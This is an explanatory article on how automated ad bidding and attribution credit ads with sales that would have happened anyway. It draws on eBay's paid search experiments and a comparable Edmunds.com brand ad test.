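# Automated ad bidding that pays for sales that would have happened anyway

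## How automated bidding and sales credit work

Search engines, social networks and shopping sites sell most of their advertising space by auction, one viewing at a time. The auctions are too fast and too numerous for people to bid in themselves, so advertisers use an auto-bidder, which is software that sets the bid for each ad opportunity and learns from past results to meet a goal the advertiser has chosen. The goal is usually conversions, which are the actions the advertiser wants people to take, most often purchases or sign-ups.

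An auto-bidder cannot directly observe whether an ad caused a purchase. It relies on credited purchases, and an attribution rule decides which ad, if any, gets the credit. The rule can credit an ad for a sale to someone who had already decided to buy. An auto-bidder set to maximize credited sales can then spend the advertiser's money on showing ads to such people, and the reported results will improve while the ads bring in few extra sales.

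### From page view to recorded sale

When a person opens a video app or types a query into a search engine, a space for an ad becomes available. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps that follow. An exchange requests bids from competing advertisers, each advertiser's bidding software returns a price, and the highest bidder gets the space, typically at the second-highest bid. (In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid.) *OneBid* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that bids for advertisers on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, allows the software tens of milliseconds per decision. Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou now each run the exchange, the selling side and the bidding side, so the advertiser's bidding software often belongs to the company that collects the money.

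When the person clicks an ad on Google, the click carries an identifier, which code on the advertiser's site stores in a cookie, a small file in the browser, according to Google. Google calls this code a tag, though much of the trade still calls it a tracking pixel, after the invisible one-pixel image that used to do the job. When the person later completes an order, the code finds the cookie and Google records a conversion, according to Google's *About conversion tracking*. The record shows that the same browser was used to click the ad and later buy something, but not whether the click led to the purchase.

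A purchase counts as a conversion only if it happens within a set time after someone sees or interacts with an ad, called the attribution window (Google says "conversion window"). By default, the window is 30 days after a click, 3 days after someone engages with a video ad and 1 day after an ad appears on the screen, according to Google's *About conversion windows*. If someone clicks on 1 March and buys on 20 March, the purchase counts under a 30-day window but not under a 10-day one. Purchases that follow an ad the buyer never clicked are called view-through conversions, and a longer window for them usually raises the number Google records, according to Google's *View-through conversion window*. The same ads and buyers can therefore produce different counts, and Google's auto-bidders optimize for whichever window the advertiser picks.

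### Who gets the credit

Many buyers see several ads before they buy. Last-touch attribution gives all the credit for a sale to the last ad the buyer saw or clicked, and for a long time most advertisers judged their online ads this way. Google's *About attribution models* illustrates the rule with a restaurant in Florence. A customer searches for "restaurant tuscany", then for two narrower phrases, and finally for a phrase that includes the restaurant's name. She clicks the restaurant's ad each time and books after the last click, so the last search gets 100% of the credit.

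That final query is a brand search, meaning it contains the advertiser's name, and the customer who typed it already had the restaurant in mind. The search page would very probably also have shown her an organic result, a link the restaurant doesn't pay for when someone clicks it.

Google's default for most conversion actions is now data-driven attribution, which splits the credit for a sale among the ads along the buyer's path. Google still offers last click as an alternative but has dropped its other fixed rules. The data-driven method compares the paths of customers who bought with those of customers who did not, and gives more credit to the steps associated with a higher chance of buying. Google's *About data-driven attribution* gives the example of a tour company whose customers buy more often when they click an ad for New York bike tours and then one for a Brooklyn waterfront tour than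 when they click only the Brooklyn ad, so the New York ad gets more credit. The New York ad may have led to more sales, or people who are keener on a bike tour may click on more ads, in which case the extra click did not help cause the sale. Adgully's *Google Ads now uses data-driven attribution as the default* quotes Google as saying that it also calibrates these models with holdback experiments, which withhold ads from some people. This should help, though an advertiser cannot tell by how much from its ordinary reports.

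Smaller conventions also skew the count toward ads. According to Google's *Advertising and attribution*, no attribution model in Google Analytics, the company's tool for measuring website traffic, credits a direct visit unless the whole path consists of direct visits. If a regular customer clicked an ad last week and today types the shop's address from memory, the purchase can therefore be credited to the ad. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining incrementality* that attribution counts sales without testing what caused them, so none of its rules establishes that removing an ad would have prevented the sale.

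### Goals and the standard bid

Google's *About Smart Bidding* lists four goals that an advertiser can hand to the software:

- Maximize conversions: get as many as the budget allows.
- Target CPA: get as many conversions as possible at an average cost the advertiser names. CPA is cost per attributed conversion, so $1,000 of ads with 50 credited sales has a CPA of $20.
- Maximize conversion value: the same as the first goal, with each sale weighted by what it is worth.
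- Target ROAS: get as much conversion value as possible at a named return on ad spend, which is credited revenue divided by ad cost.

The standard bid for a CPA target is simple:

bid = T × p

Here T is the target CPA and p is the predicted probability that the opportunity ends in a credited conversion. With a target of $10 and a 5% chance of a sale after a click, the software bids 50 cents for the click. When advertisers bid for each showing of an ad, p is the chance of a click multiplied by the chance of a sale after the click. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* also describes setting bids from the target and the likelihood of a conversion. For a ROAS target, the software divides the predicted revenue by the target ratio.

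The formula comes out of a constrained problem. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *TUGB*, who built an auto-bidder for the Chinese retailer JD.com, write it roughly like this:

maximize Σ xᵢvᵢ

subject to Σ xᵢcᵢ ≤ B and Σ xᵢcᵢ ≤ T × Σ xᵢvᵢ

For each opportunity i, xᵢ is 1 if the advertiser wins it and 0 if not, cᵢ is its cost, and vᵢ is the conversion that follows, if there is one. B is the budget. The goal is to get as many conversions as possible without exceeding the budget or the average cost limit.

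The usual way to solve this is to put a price on each constraint, say μ for every dollar of budget and ν for every dollar by which spending exceeds the CPA limit. An opportunity is then worth winning when

vᵢ − μcᵢ − ν(cᵢ − Tvᵢ) > 0, which rearranges to cᵢ < vᵢ × (1 + νT) / (μ + ν)

In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid does not change what it pays, so the best bid is the right-hand side with the predicted probability p in place of the unknown vᵢ. This equals T × p times a multiplier. If the budget is not binding, the multiplier is above 1, because the winner pays less than it bids and the average cost stays under the limit. A tight budget lowers the multiplier. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (Badanidiyuru, 2026) shows that in a first-price auction without a budget limit, the best uniform multiplier is exactly 1, so the bid is T × p.

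At any given moment the multiplier is the same for every person the ad might reach, so bids differ between people only because p differs. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) similarly splits the value behind a bid into relative magnitudes, which the platform predicts, and one uniform factor, which comes from the advertiser's target. The advertiser can raise or lower all bids together but can't change who ranks above whom.

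The inputs to p therefore matter. Google's list of signals includes the text of the search query, whether the person has browsed the advertiser's products before, and how recently they added one to their cart, since someone who filled a cart a week ago is more likely to buy than someone who filled one a month ago. These signals are good predictors of a purchase, but one would also use them to find people who would buy without an ad.

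### Credited sales become training data

The prediction comes from a model trained on past ad clicks. Chen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *See Beyond a Single View*, describe how this usually works in industrial systems such as the one they work on at Alibaba. The platform's attribution rule labels each past click as a success or a failure, the conversion model learns from those labels, and its predictions guide the automated bids. Under last-click attribution, every click before the last one on a buyer's path gets the same negative label as a click that led to no sale.

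The same clicks and purchases get very different labels under different attribution rules. In *MAC*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) released 79 million ad clicks from 21 days of traffic on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and labelled each click under four rules. The share of clicks counted as successes was 1.6% under last-click attribution, 1.8% under first-click, 4.3% under a data-driven model and 5.3% under a linear rule, which spreads credit evenly over the path. Part of the difference arises because splitting one sale among several clicks marks more clicks as successes. Wu and colleagues write that no single rule fully captures what caused a conversion.

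A dataset like this one has a more basic limitation under any of the four rules, because every row is an ad click. A model can learn from it who buys after clicking, but can't compare their buying rate with that of similar people from whom the platform withheld the ad, because the dataset has no rows for them. *Statistical Learning from Attribution Sets* (2026) deals with systems that provide even less information, giving only a set of candidate clicks for each purchase.

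Suppose that people who search for a shop by name often buy after clicking its ad. Their clicks enter the training data as successes, so the model predicts a high p for the next person who searches for the shop by name, and the bid goes up. The ad then wins more of these auctions, which adds more of these searchers to the data with a sale attached. The prediction is correct, because these people do often buy, so the data never contradicts it.

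A faster loop adjusts the multiplier. Competitors and traffic change all day, so any fixed setting soon stops being the best one, as Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation*. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes one type of controller that uses spending and conversions from the most recent intervals to estimate how both would respond to a higher or lower bid, then chooses the bid that would bring the average CPA back to target. When cheap credited sales come in, the average falls below the target and the controller can bid more. The target can also come from the loop, because the CPA that Google recommends to an advertiser with a sales history is the average from the last 30 days, adjusted for delayed conversions.

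Current research is mostly about better ways to adjust bids. Li and colleagues train a single model on Kuaishou's logs from many kinds of campaign, from app registrations to purchases. The model takes a sequence of past states and bids, along with the future value and cost ratio the operator wants, and continues the sequence. It resets the multiplier about every ten minutes. Kuaishou has run it in full since May 2026, and the platform's revenue from these campaigns, after refunds for overspending, rose by 2.2%. Yuan and colleagues first train a model to imitate logged bids, then improve it in a simulator also trained on the logs. They use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns reward. The reward is the number of conversions, scaled down if the CPA exceeds the target. On JD.com's search ads, the system raised spending by 2.32% and "target cost", which is roughly conversions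 valued at the advertiser's target price, by 3.57%.

Yuan and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward wherever their simulators disagree, to keep the bidder from exploiting errors in the simulation, but they include no similar term for errors in the credit. Li and colleagues maximize what they call "credited conversion value", and acknowledge that the true business effect of a bid is "delayed, counterfactual, and unsafe to query through online exploration". Both teams report gains in spending, platform revenue and credited sales. These gains could come from extra buyers, from better selection of people who were going to buy anyway, or from both, and the reported figures are not enough to tell which.

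### Baseline and lift

Lewis and Wong (2018), in *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution*, both writing from Netflix, separate the two with about the simplest model possible. Leaving out random error, and with a and b for their Greek letters, it is

y = a + b × x

where y is the expected number of conversions from a person and x is the number of ads shown to that person. The baseline a is the probability that the person buys without being shown the ad. The lift b is what one ad adds, the probability of buying with the ad minus the baseline. Summed over people, lift gives the incremental conversions. (Lewis and Wong themselves keep the word lift for the ratio b/a, and warn against relying on it. A thousand extra sales are worth the same to the advertiser whether they come on top of 1,000 baseline sales or 10,000.)

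If one ad costs c, two prices follow:

CPA = c / (a + b)

CPIA = c / b

CPIA is the cost per incremental conversion. Platform reports normally show CPA instead, which can look excellent when a is large, even if b is close to zero.

The standard bid has the same flaw. When a person's purchase after seeing the ad would be fully credited to the ad, p is a + b, so the bid is T × a + T × b. The advertiser gains only from the second term, because the baseline sale would have happened without the ad. The bid is still consistent with the data the auto-bidder uses, which attribute the whole purchase to the ad. If the software withholds the ad and the person buys anyway, the campaign gets no credit. If it shows the ad, the campaign is credited with a + b sales on average.

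Lewis and Wong propose instead that advertisers pay no more for an ad than b times the gross profit on a sale, which removes the baseline from the bid. There is also a formal proof that bidding on lift serves the advertiser better. But b is hard to measure because people who see ads differ from people who do not. Marketers aim at their best prospects, and active internet users both see more ads and buy more online. Simply comparing the two groups would attribute these differences to the ad. Advertisers can address this with an incrementality test, an experiment that withholds ads from a comparison group, at random where possible.

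Platforms can also credit ads with too few sales, because an ad may cause a purchase that falls outside the window or happens on a device the platform fails to connect with the click. Rijo cites the measurement firm Measured, which reported in May 2026 that platform reports can understate the incremental value of YouTube and Google's Demand Gen campaigns by up to four times. The formula p = a + b therefore applies when tracking is complete, and for some kinds of advertising the credited figure will be below b.

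### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. An advertiser can reach three audiences, and every buyer who clicked the ad counts as an attributed sale.

| Audience | Price per click | Buy after clicking | Baseline | Lift | CPA | CPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand searchers | $0.50 | 10% | 9.9% | 0.1 points | $5 | $500 |
| Past site visitors | $1.00 | 4% | 3% | 1 point | $25 | $100 |
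| Strangers | $1.00 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.8 points | $100 | $125 |

Brand searchers have the lowest CPA of any audience but by far the highest CPIA. Their baseline is very close to their buying rate, which is plausible because eBay's experiments found no measurable short-term benefit from brand search ads.

In this example, the advertiser spends $1,000, split equally at first among brand searchers, past visitors and strangers. The auto-bidder then shifts the money based on the credited results, to $700 for brand searchers, $250 for past visitors and $50 for strangers.

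| | Equal thirds | $700 / $250 / $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed sales | 83.3 | 150.5 |
| CPA | $12.00 | $6.64 |
| Incremental sales | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| CPIA | $150 | $233 |

The $700 buys 1,400 clicks from people searching for the brand. Those clicks bring 140 attributed sales, of which 1.4 are incremental. The advertiser's dashboard shows sales up 80% and the cost per sale down by nearly half. If each incremental sale earns $200 in gross profit, the campaign has gone from making about $333 after ad costs to losing $140.

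Lowering the target first cuts the audience whose sales depend most on the ad. With a bid of T × p and a target of $200, equal to the gross profit, the software offers $20 for a click from a brand searcher, $8 for a past visitor and $2 for a stranger. At the prices in the table, it buys all three. It stops buying strangers when the target falls below $100, past visitors below $25 and brand searchers below $5. Bidding on lift alone, at the same $200, would produce offers of 20 cents for brand searchers, $2.00 for past visitors and $1.60 for strangers, which would buy the past visitors and strangers but not the brand searchers. No single target reproduces those bids, because the ad caused 1% of sales to brand searchers, 25% to past visitors and 80% to strangers.

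The example is crude because it assumes prices stay fixed however much the advertiser buys. In reality, only so many people search for a shop's name, which limits how much of the budget can shift toward them. The example also assumes the software can tell the audiences apart, which is realistic given the signals Google lists.

### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

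The amount of damage depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results in which pushing harder on the measure can remain useful, become useless or do harm. It does harm when extreme values are much more common in the gap than in the goal. In the invented example, which is only a loose analogue, the gap is the baseline. The baseline varies by almost ten percentage points between audiences, while lift varies by less than one, so ranking people by the sum of the two mostly ranks them by baseline.

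David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classified several forms of Goodhart's law in 2018. In the regressional form, which *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes as a correlation that breaks at the optimum, choosing the cases with the highest score also chooses those where the score most overstates the goal, such as audiences with a high baseline. In the causal form, the measure and the goal are correlated, but the measure does not cause the goal, so raising the measure directly, such as by showing ads to people on their way to the checkout, does not advance the goal. In the adversarial form, another party with its own aims learns what raises the measure and acts to raise it, as an ad network might if advertisers paid it per credited sale.

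## eBay switches off its search ads

In 2012 eBay stopped buying search ads in some places, kept buying them in others, and compared the sales. It was one of the ten largest spenders on internet advertising in the United States, and its software managed bids on more than 100 million keywords, the search terms that trigger ads. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) describes the tests. Almost everyone who came through ads on searches for eBay's own name would have come anyway. Ads on all other searches earned back roughly 37 cents in short-term revenue per dollar spent.

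All three economists worked for eBay during the research, so they could use the site's own sales records to count purchases by people who never clicked an ad. The journal *Econometrica* published the final version of the study in 2015.

### Searches for eBay by name

Someone who types "ebay shoes" into a search engine most likely wants to go to eBay. The free link to eBay is just below the ad and leads to the same site, but eBay pays only for clicks on the ad. Blake and colleagues expected that if the ad disappeared, the same people would click the free link.

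In March 2012 eBay stopped buying these brand ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but kept buying them on Google. Total clicks to eBay from Microsoft's engine, paid and free, were 5.6% lower afterwards. But online shopping is seasonal, and some of that drop would have happened even with the ads running.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences to remove seasonal effects. It subtracts the change in a place where the ads continued from the change over the same period in a place where they stopped. Anything that affected both places equally cancels out. The remainder is the effect of the ads, provided the two places would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

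With Google as the comparison, the loss shrank to 0.5% of clicks, so eBay kept 99.5% of the traffic without paying for it. The lost clicks equaled about 1.5% of the paid ones, and some of the people behind them may have typed eBay's address instead. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so the loss could plausibly have been about 4% of all clicks. Even then, nearly nine in ten of the clicks eBay had been paying for would have arrived free.

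eBay repeated the test on Google in July 2012. Free clicks rose when the ads stopped, and traffic moved back to the paid link when they resumed. Total traffic from Google was 3% lower while the ads were off. This is a plain before-and-after figure, like the 5.6% on Microsoft's engine, because eBay was running no brand ads elsewhere that could serve as a comparison. Blake and colleagues think a control group would have reduced it too.

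In the third test, in January 2013, eBay stopped its brand ads on Google in 8 of Germany's 16 states, chosen at random, and this time the researchers looked at sales. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in the *Supplement to “Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness”*, estimated the ads' effect on sales at −0.1%, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Two variants of the calculation also gave small negative estimates.

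The German result is weaker evidence than it looks, because its standard error is so large that the ads could have raised sales by almost 2% without the test detecting it. A rise of that size might well have paid for the ads. The clicks are stronger evidence against eBay's brand ads. People who searched for eBay and saw no ad went to the site anyway, and there is no obvious reason they would have bought less once there.

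### All the other keywords

eBay also bid on product searches such as "cell phone" and "used gibson les paul". Here an ad has a better chance of making a difference. Someone looking for a used guitar may not know that eBay has them, and eBay's free link may be far down the page or missing.

Google had recently begun to let advertisers set bids by location, which made a regional test possible. The United States has 210 television market areas, each usually a large city and its surroundings. The researchers picked 133 of them at random as candidates. They then drew groups of 68 from the candidates, discarded several groups whose past weekly sales had not closely tracked those of the other candidates, and settled on a split of 68 and 65. They flipped a coin to choose which group would lose its ads. eBay stopped all bidding on non-brand keywords in the 68 areas for 60 days, starting in late May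 2012, and continued as usual in the other 142.

The estimate again comes from difference-in-differences, now as a regression:

ln(sales in area i on day t) = β × AdsOn + area effect + day effect + error

AdsOn is 1 for an area where ads ran during the test. The area effect accounts for constant differences between areas, such as higher sales in San Francisco than in Butte, Montana. The day effect accounts for weekends, holidays and the season. β is the proportional difference the ads made to sales. If sales had grown by 10% where the ads stayed on and by 9.3% where they stopped, β would be about 0.006.

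The ads raised total sales by an estimated 0.66%. This effect was not statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.55 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4% to 1.7%. A 2013 draft of *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* gave an estimate of 0.44%.

Attributed sales in the 68 areas fell by over 72%. eBay credited an ad with everything a person bought within 24 hours of clicking it. Some attributed sales remained because neither Google nor eBay could locate everyone correctly. For example, a person who clicked an ad while travelling but had the parcel sent home could count as a buyer in an area without ads. A manager who watched only attributed sales would have seen most of the sales from this kind of advertising disappear, even though total sales in the same areas barely changed relative to the rest of the country. eBay kept the dollar amounts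 secret, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the attributed sales was incremental.

The researchers matched the groups on past sales, so the 68 areas were not a purely random sample. To check whether this mattered, they repeated the estimate using only the initial random draw of 133 candidate areas. The estimated effect fell to 0.2%, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. They had left out auction sales because bidders from areas with and without ads compete for the same items, but including those sales gave much the same effect.

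### Who responded, and who clicked

Some people may respond strongly to ads even when the average effect is close to zero. Blake and colleagues therefore grouped eBay's customers by how many purchases they had made in the year before the test, and estimated the effect for each group separately.

The ads had their largest effect on people who had never bought anything on eBay. They also significantly increased purchases by people who had bought once or twice in the past year, but their effect was near zero for people who had bought three or more times. The effect also grew with the time since a person's last purchase. It was not measurable for people who had bought within the past two months, and it was large for people who had not bought anything for over a year.

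The ads' effect depended on how well the person already knew eBay. It did not vary significantly with local income, unemployment or household size. The researchers also estimated separate effects for 378 product categories, and fewer than 5% were significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce. Blake and colleagues conclude that search ads work by informing people: someone who has not thought of eBay as a place to buy guitars learns something from the ad that a regular customer already knows.

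Most of the money, however, went on ads clicked by regular customers. They shopped more, so they searched more and clicked more ads, and eBay paid for every click. The more often people bought on eBay, the more likely they were to have bought at least once after clicking an ad. Even people who made more than 50 purchases a year made about 4% of those purchases after clicking a paid ad.

In Lewis and Wong's notation, a regular customer has a large baseline a and a lift b close to zero, while a newcomer has a small a and a positive b. Attribution credits the ads with a + b for both. eBay's regular customers therefore looked like an excellent audience when judged by credited sales, even though the ads lifted their purchases the least. Blake and colleagues point out that advertisers often target high-value repeat customers for this reason and treat the least active customers as the least valuable.

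### The return on the spending

The return on an ad budget is the extra revenue divided by the cost, minus 1. Write R₁ for revenue with the ads, R₀ for revenue without them, and S₁ for spending. The regression gives β ≈ (R₁ − R₀)/R₀, which means R₀ ≈ R₁/(1 + β). Substituting this for R₀ gives

return = β/(1 + β) × R₁/S₁ − 1

With revenue and spending in millions of dollars a year, this is

0.00659/1.00659 × 2,880.64/51 − 1 = −0.63

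The ads brought in about $19 million for $51 million, a loss of 63 cents on the dollar. Revenue here means what eBay itself earns, not the price of the goods. The 95% interval runs from −124% to −3%. (A return below −100% would mean that the ads drove sales away, which nobody seriously proposes.)

Blake and colleagues compared this result with what an analyst would have estimated without an experiment, from how revenue and ad spending moved together before the test. In a simple regression across areas and days, 10% more spending was associated with about 9% more revenue, or 1.3% more after controlling for area and day. To make these estimates comparable with β, the researchers multiplied them by 3.51, the difference the test had made to the logarithm of spending.

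| Method | Effect on log sales | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, no controls | 3.106 | 4,173% |
| Ordinary data, area and day controls | 0.442 | 1,632% |
| Experiment | 0.0066 | −63% |

The first two rows are absurd if taken literally, because they imply that the ads produced about 76% and 31% of eBay's US revenue and that sales should have collapsed in the 68 areas. The estimates are too high because eBay's spending depended on its customers' behavior. When people are in the mood to shop, they search and click more, which raises the spending of an advertiser that pays by the click, and they also buy more. Controls for area and day remove some of this bias, but not the part that varies from one area to another on the same day.

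Google recommended a formula with a similar flaw. According to Blake and colleagues, Google's help page in March 2013 advised advertisers to take the revenue from sales made through their ads, subtract the cost of the ads, and divide by that cost. This is ROAS minus 1, and it counts sales that would have happened anyway as gains. Blake and colleagues add that ad sellers, publishers and analytics consultants all benefit when advertisers raise their budgets.

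The −63% figure is less certain than the interval suggests, because the interval allows for error in β but not in the revenue and spending figures. Company policy kept the researchers from publishing eBay's real revenue and spending for the test areas, so they used public sources. For revenue, they scaled eBay's reported 2012 marketplace revenue to the US share of goods sold. For spending, they multiplied a monthly figure of $4.25 million, reported in the press in September 2010, by twelve. The two figures are therefore about two years apart.

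The estimated return depends on how much eBay spent on the ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Out $26 Million Per Month With eBay "Experiment"* (2007) repeated a trade estimate that eBay spent $26 million a month on Google ads in the US. At that rate, or $312 million a year, the return would be −94%. If eBay spent less than $51 million a year, the return would improve, but the central estimate would stay negative as long as spending was above $19 million. Below about $49 million, the top of the confidence interval would be above zero, so the negative return would no longer be statistically significant.

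In their supplement, Blake and colleagues also estimate the return without the public totals. They regress revenue in dollars on ad spending in dollars, by area and day, using the variation that the experiment created. Each dollar of ads brought in 20 cents, with a standard error of 16 cents, so the return was −80% and the confidence interval excludes breaking even. They prefer the −63% estimate because a few very large areas can dominate a regression in dollars, but the agreement between the two estimates makes the loss more believable. Mistakes in locating buyers also shrink the measured effect. Scaling up the 0.66% to allow for the 28% of attributed sales that remained in the areas without ads gives a return of about −49%.

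### Google's 89%

The results became public in March 2013. eBay spokeswoman Johnna Hoff told Reuters that the ads had brought in far less extra revenue than expected because existing customers "would have come to eBay regardless". Google declined to comment on the study, but a spokesman said the company's own research on hundreds of advertisers had found that more than 89% of search ad clicks were visits the advertisers would not have received without the ads.

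That figure comes from *Incremental Clicks Impact Of Search Advertising*, by Chan, Yuan and colleagues at Google. They looked for advertisers that had suddenly cut their search spending by more than 95%, and fitted a statistical model to predict how many clicks each would have received had it kept spending. Suppose an advertiser gets 400 free clicks and 300 paid clicks a month, and after stopping its ads gets 500 free clicks. It has lost 200 clicks overall, so 200 of the 300 paid clicks, or 67%, were incremental. Across 446 of these spending cuts between October 2010 and March 2011, the average incremental share, weighted by the number of paid clicks, was 89%.

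These advertisers were not randomly assigned to stop their ads, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a randomized experiment would be more rigorous. The larger problem is that they did not measure purchases or count visits that came from outside the search page. If a shopper finds no ad, types in the advertiser's address and buys the same thing, they still count the lost ad click as incremental.

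Google's researchers later broke the figure down by where the advertiser appeared in the free results. *Impact Of Ranking Of Organic Search Results* (Chan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that two-thirds of ad clicks came from pages with no free link to the advertiser. It counted all of those clicks as incremental, since users had no free link to click instead. Where the advertiser also held the top free result, it estimated that only 50% of ad clicks were incremental. Searches for a company's name usually fall into this second group, and in eBay's own test on Microsoft's search engine, about 1.5% of ad clicks were incremental. *Incremental Clicks Impact of Mobile Search Advertising* (Lysen, 2013) used the same approach for 327 advertisers and estimated that 88% of mobile ad clicks were incremental.

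Blake and colleagues accept that eBay's non-brand ads brought extra clicks, but argue that those clicks did not become extra sales. Their 2014 paper is inconsistent about how many clicks were extra. It gives the total loss of clicks as roughly 58% of the paid clicks lost, then concludes that 42% of paid clicks were newly acquired. But if 58% of the paid clicks never came back, then 58% were extra, which also fits the paper's later statement that a majority were not recovered. Both figures are well below 89%.

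Clicks can fall without a fall in sales because one shopper may go back and forth between Google and eBay several times in a sitting, and each return through an ad counts as another click. The researchers therefore also counted visits, treating a whole shopping session as one. When visits from paid search fell by 1%, visits from free search results rose by 0.5% and visits by people who went straight to eBay rose by 0.23%. These percentages have different bases, so adding them does not give the share of visits recovered. Blake and colleagues infer that most, and perhaps all, of the lost visitors reached eBay another way.

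### Later purchases, rivals and odd ads

A 60-day test doesn't measure any effect the ads have after it ends. This matters most for new customers, since a person who discovers eBay through an ad may go on buying there for years. Blake and colleagues argue that any long-term benefit must be small, because most of the spending went on people who already knew the site and kept visiting without the ads. They don't say how much a new customer would have to be worth for the ads to pay.

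Their reply is convincing for regular customers but less so for new ones. By their own figures, each dollar of ads earned 37 cents during the test, so the customers behind those sales would have to bring in another 63 cents later, or 1.7 times as much, for the ads to break even. They could easily do so if many became lasting customers, but it is unlikely if most bought only once, and the test was too short to show which happened. This doubt doesn't apply to the brand ads, because anyone who searches for eBay by name has already heard of it.

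A better argument for brand ads is that if eBay leaves the space above its free link empty, a rival can buy it and take some of the visitors. Blake and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two competitors would both save money by not bidding on brand searches, but each is tempted to bid for the other's traffic. They report that rivals did not take the space after eBay stopped bidding, although some retailers were already buying ads on phrases like "ebay shoes" and kept doing so. Companies with keener rivals or less famous names may lose more by stopping their ads, and a test at the car-shopping site Edmunds.com had a different result.

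People in search advertising had another explanation, that eBay's ads were bad. eBay had a reputation for bidding on nearly everything, and Search Engine Land's *eBay's “Paid Search Is Ineffective” Study Gains Buzz And Skeptics, Again* mentions a past eBay ad that invited people to bid on cancer. In Quartz's *Are search ads a waste of money?*, Larry Kim, founder of the search marketing company WordStream, called eBay's use of paid search "among the worst in the business".

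This is a fair objection to generalizing from eBay, as Blake and colleagues do when they suggest that other well-known brands are probably wasting money too. A better campaign might have reached more of the newcomers who responded to ads. But poor ads cannot explain the main result. If the ads had simply been irrelevant, few people would have clicked them and then bought something, so eBay would have had few attributed sales to lose. It had plenty, but most of those buyers would have bought without the ad.

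### What eBay's software maximized

Blake and colleagues say little about the bidding software beyond its size and its daily updates. Other accounts fill in part of the picture:

- Skinner (2010), in *Computer-implemented method and system for managing keyword bidding prices*, an eBay patent, covers software that works out the revenue per click of a keyword and generates a bid from it. The patent does not prove that eBay was using this method in 2012.
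- Tom Fastner, an eBay data architect, told Tullett (2012), for *Inside eBay's business intelligence*, that the company tracked 170 million keywords and worked out what it was willing to bid on each to reach the top five positions. The system ran once a day and sent a file to the search engines at 9 a.m.
- According to MediaPost's *eBay Taps Anchor's Predictive Keyword Bid Tool*, eBay also adopted an outside tool to predict the value of each keyword, even for keywords with no record of conversions.
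- SLI Systems, a company that sells search software, reported on a talk by eBay's head of internet marketing, Matt Ackley. About 100 people worked on the system, with the aim of earning a positive return while staying within budget.

Most likely, the software bid according to the revenue that followed a click, perhaps with a target position on the page. None of these accounts mentions subtracting the purchases that would have happened without the click. If the software did bid this way, it had the same flaw as the standard bid of T × p, applied to keywords instead of people.

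The most wasteful part of the program, though, was a human decision to buy ads on the word "eBay". Holland (2006), in *EBay's VP Search Marketing Reveals Bidding Strategies & Top Concerns*, reports that Ackley said people called him an idiot whenever he mentioned these ads. He answered that eBay had run numerous tests and had proven the case "through analytics". So Ackley had heard the right objection more than five years before the experiments and had dismissed it based on some kind of measurement.

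The experiments also don't establish that the software sought out regular customers. eBay set its bids by keyword, and Blake and colleagues note that advertisers could not yet target known individuals online as a catalog company does by mail. Regular customers would have used up much of the budget under any bidding rule because they click more. The software may have made this worse by raising bids on the phrases that regular customers type, since those phrases would earn more per click. The eBay tests don't show whether it did, because they only compared having ads with not having them. Finding out would require tracking the mix of buyers over months as the bids changed, or running the software in some areas and fixed bids in others.

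The people who ran the system seem to have kept trusting the credited figures. *Ebay study*, published by the W. P. Carey School of Business in May 2012, the month the regional test began, presented eBay's keyword buying as a success of data analysis because the company had learned which keywords "were bringing people in". In November 2012, four months after the test ended, Fastner told Tullett that the keyword project alone had probably paid for all of eBay's data systems, and that missing a single daily update could cost millions. By the experiment's estimate, a full day without any non-brand search ads in the United States would have cost eBay about $50,000 in revenue, or a little under half a million dollars in goods sold.

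## Cases where the ads did bring buyers

In 2015 Edmunds.com, a website with information for car buyers, stopped its brand ads in half of the country's television markets and lost more than half of the visits those ads had brought in. The experiment, reported in *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising* (Goette, Coviello and Gneezy, 2017), tested whether eBay's result would hold for a more typical company.

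Edmunds was well known, though far less so than eBay. It had 700 employees, took in over $200 million a year and ranked 559th among US websites by popularity, according to *An experiment to estimate the effectiveness of branded search ads*, the three economists' VoxEU column on the test. The economists randomly chose 105 of the 210 markets, balancing the two halves on market size and Edmunds's existing popularity. From August to November 2015 they counted paid and free visits in every market, first with the ads running everywhere and then with the ads off in the chosen 105.

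Paid visits in those markets fell to almost zero. Free visits rose relative to the other markets but replaced less than half of the lost visits. In markets where brand ads had supplied a large share of Edmunds's traffic, the site lost 72% of the visits from those ads. In eBay's test on Microsoft's search engine, by contrast, free clicks replaced nearly all of the paid ones, and the total fell by only about 0.5%.

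The economists note that Edmunds had competitors of similar size and popularity that offered similar services. They think the missing visitors probably went to rivals that had bid on the word "Edmunds", but they did not track the visitors there, and they write that they "do not yet know why" the two companies' results differ so much. The ads clearly brought people to the site, but the economists counted visits and not revenue, so they could not tell whether the ads paid for themselves.

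### How rivals change the baseline

How many sales a company's search ad adds depends on what the search page shows without it. If the company's free link moves to the top of the page, nearly everyone who searched for the company clicks it. If a rival's ad takes the top spot, some people click that instead, so the company would lose more sales without its own ad. The company's reports can look the same in both cases, because attribution credits its ad with every sale that follows a click.

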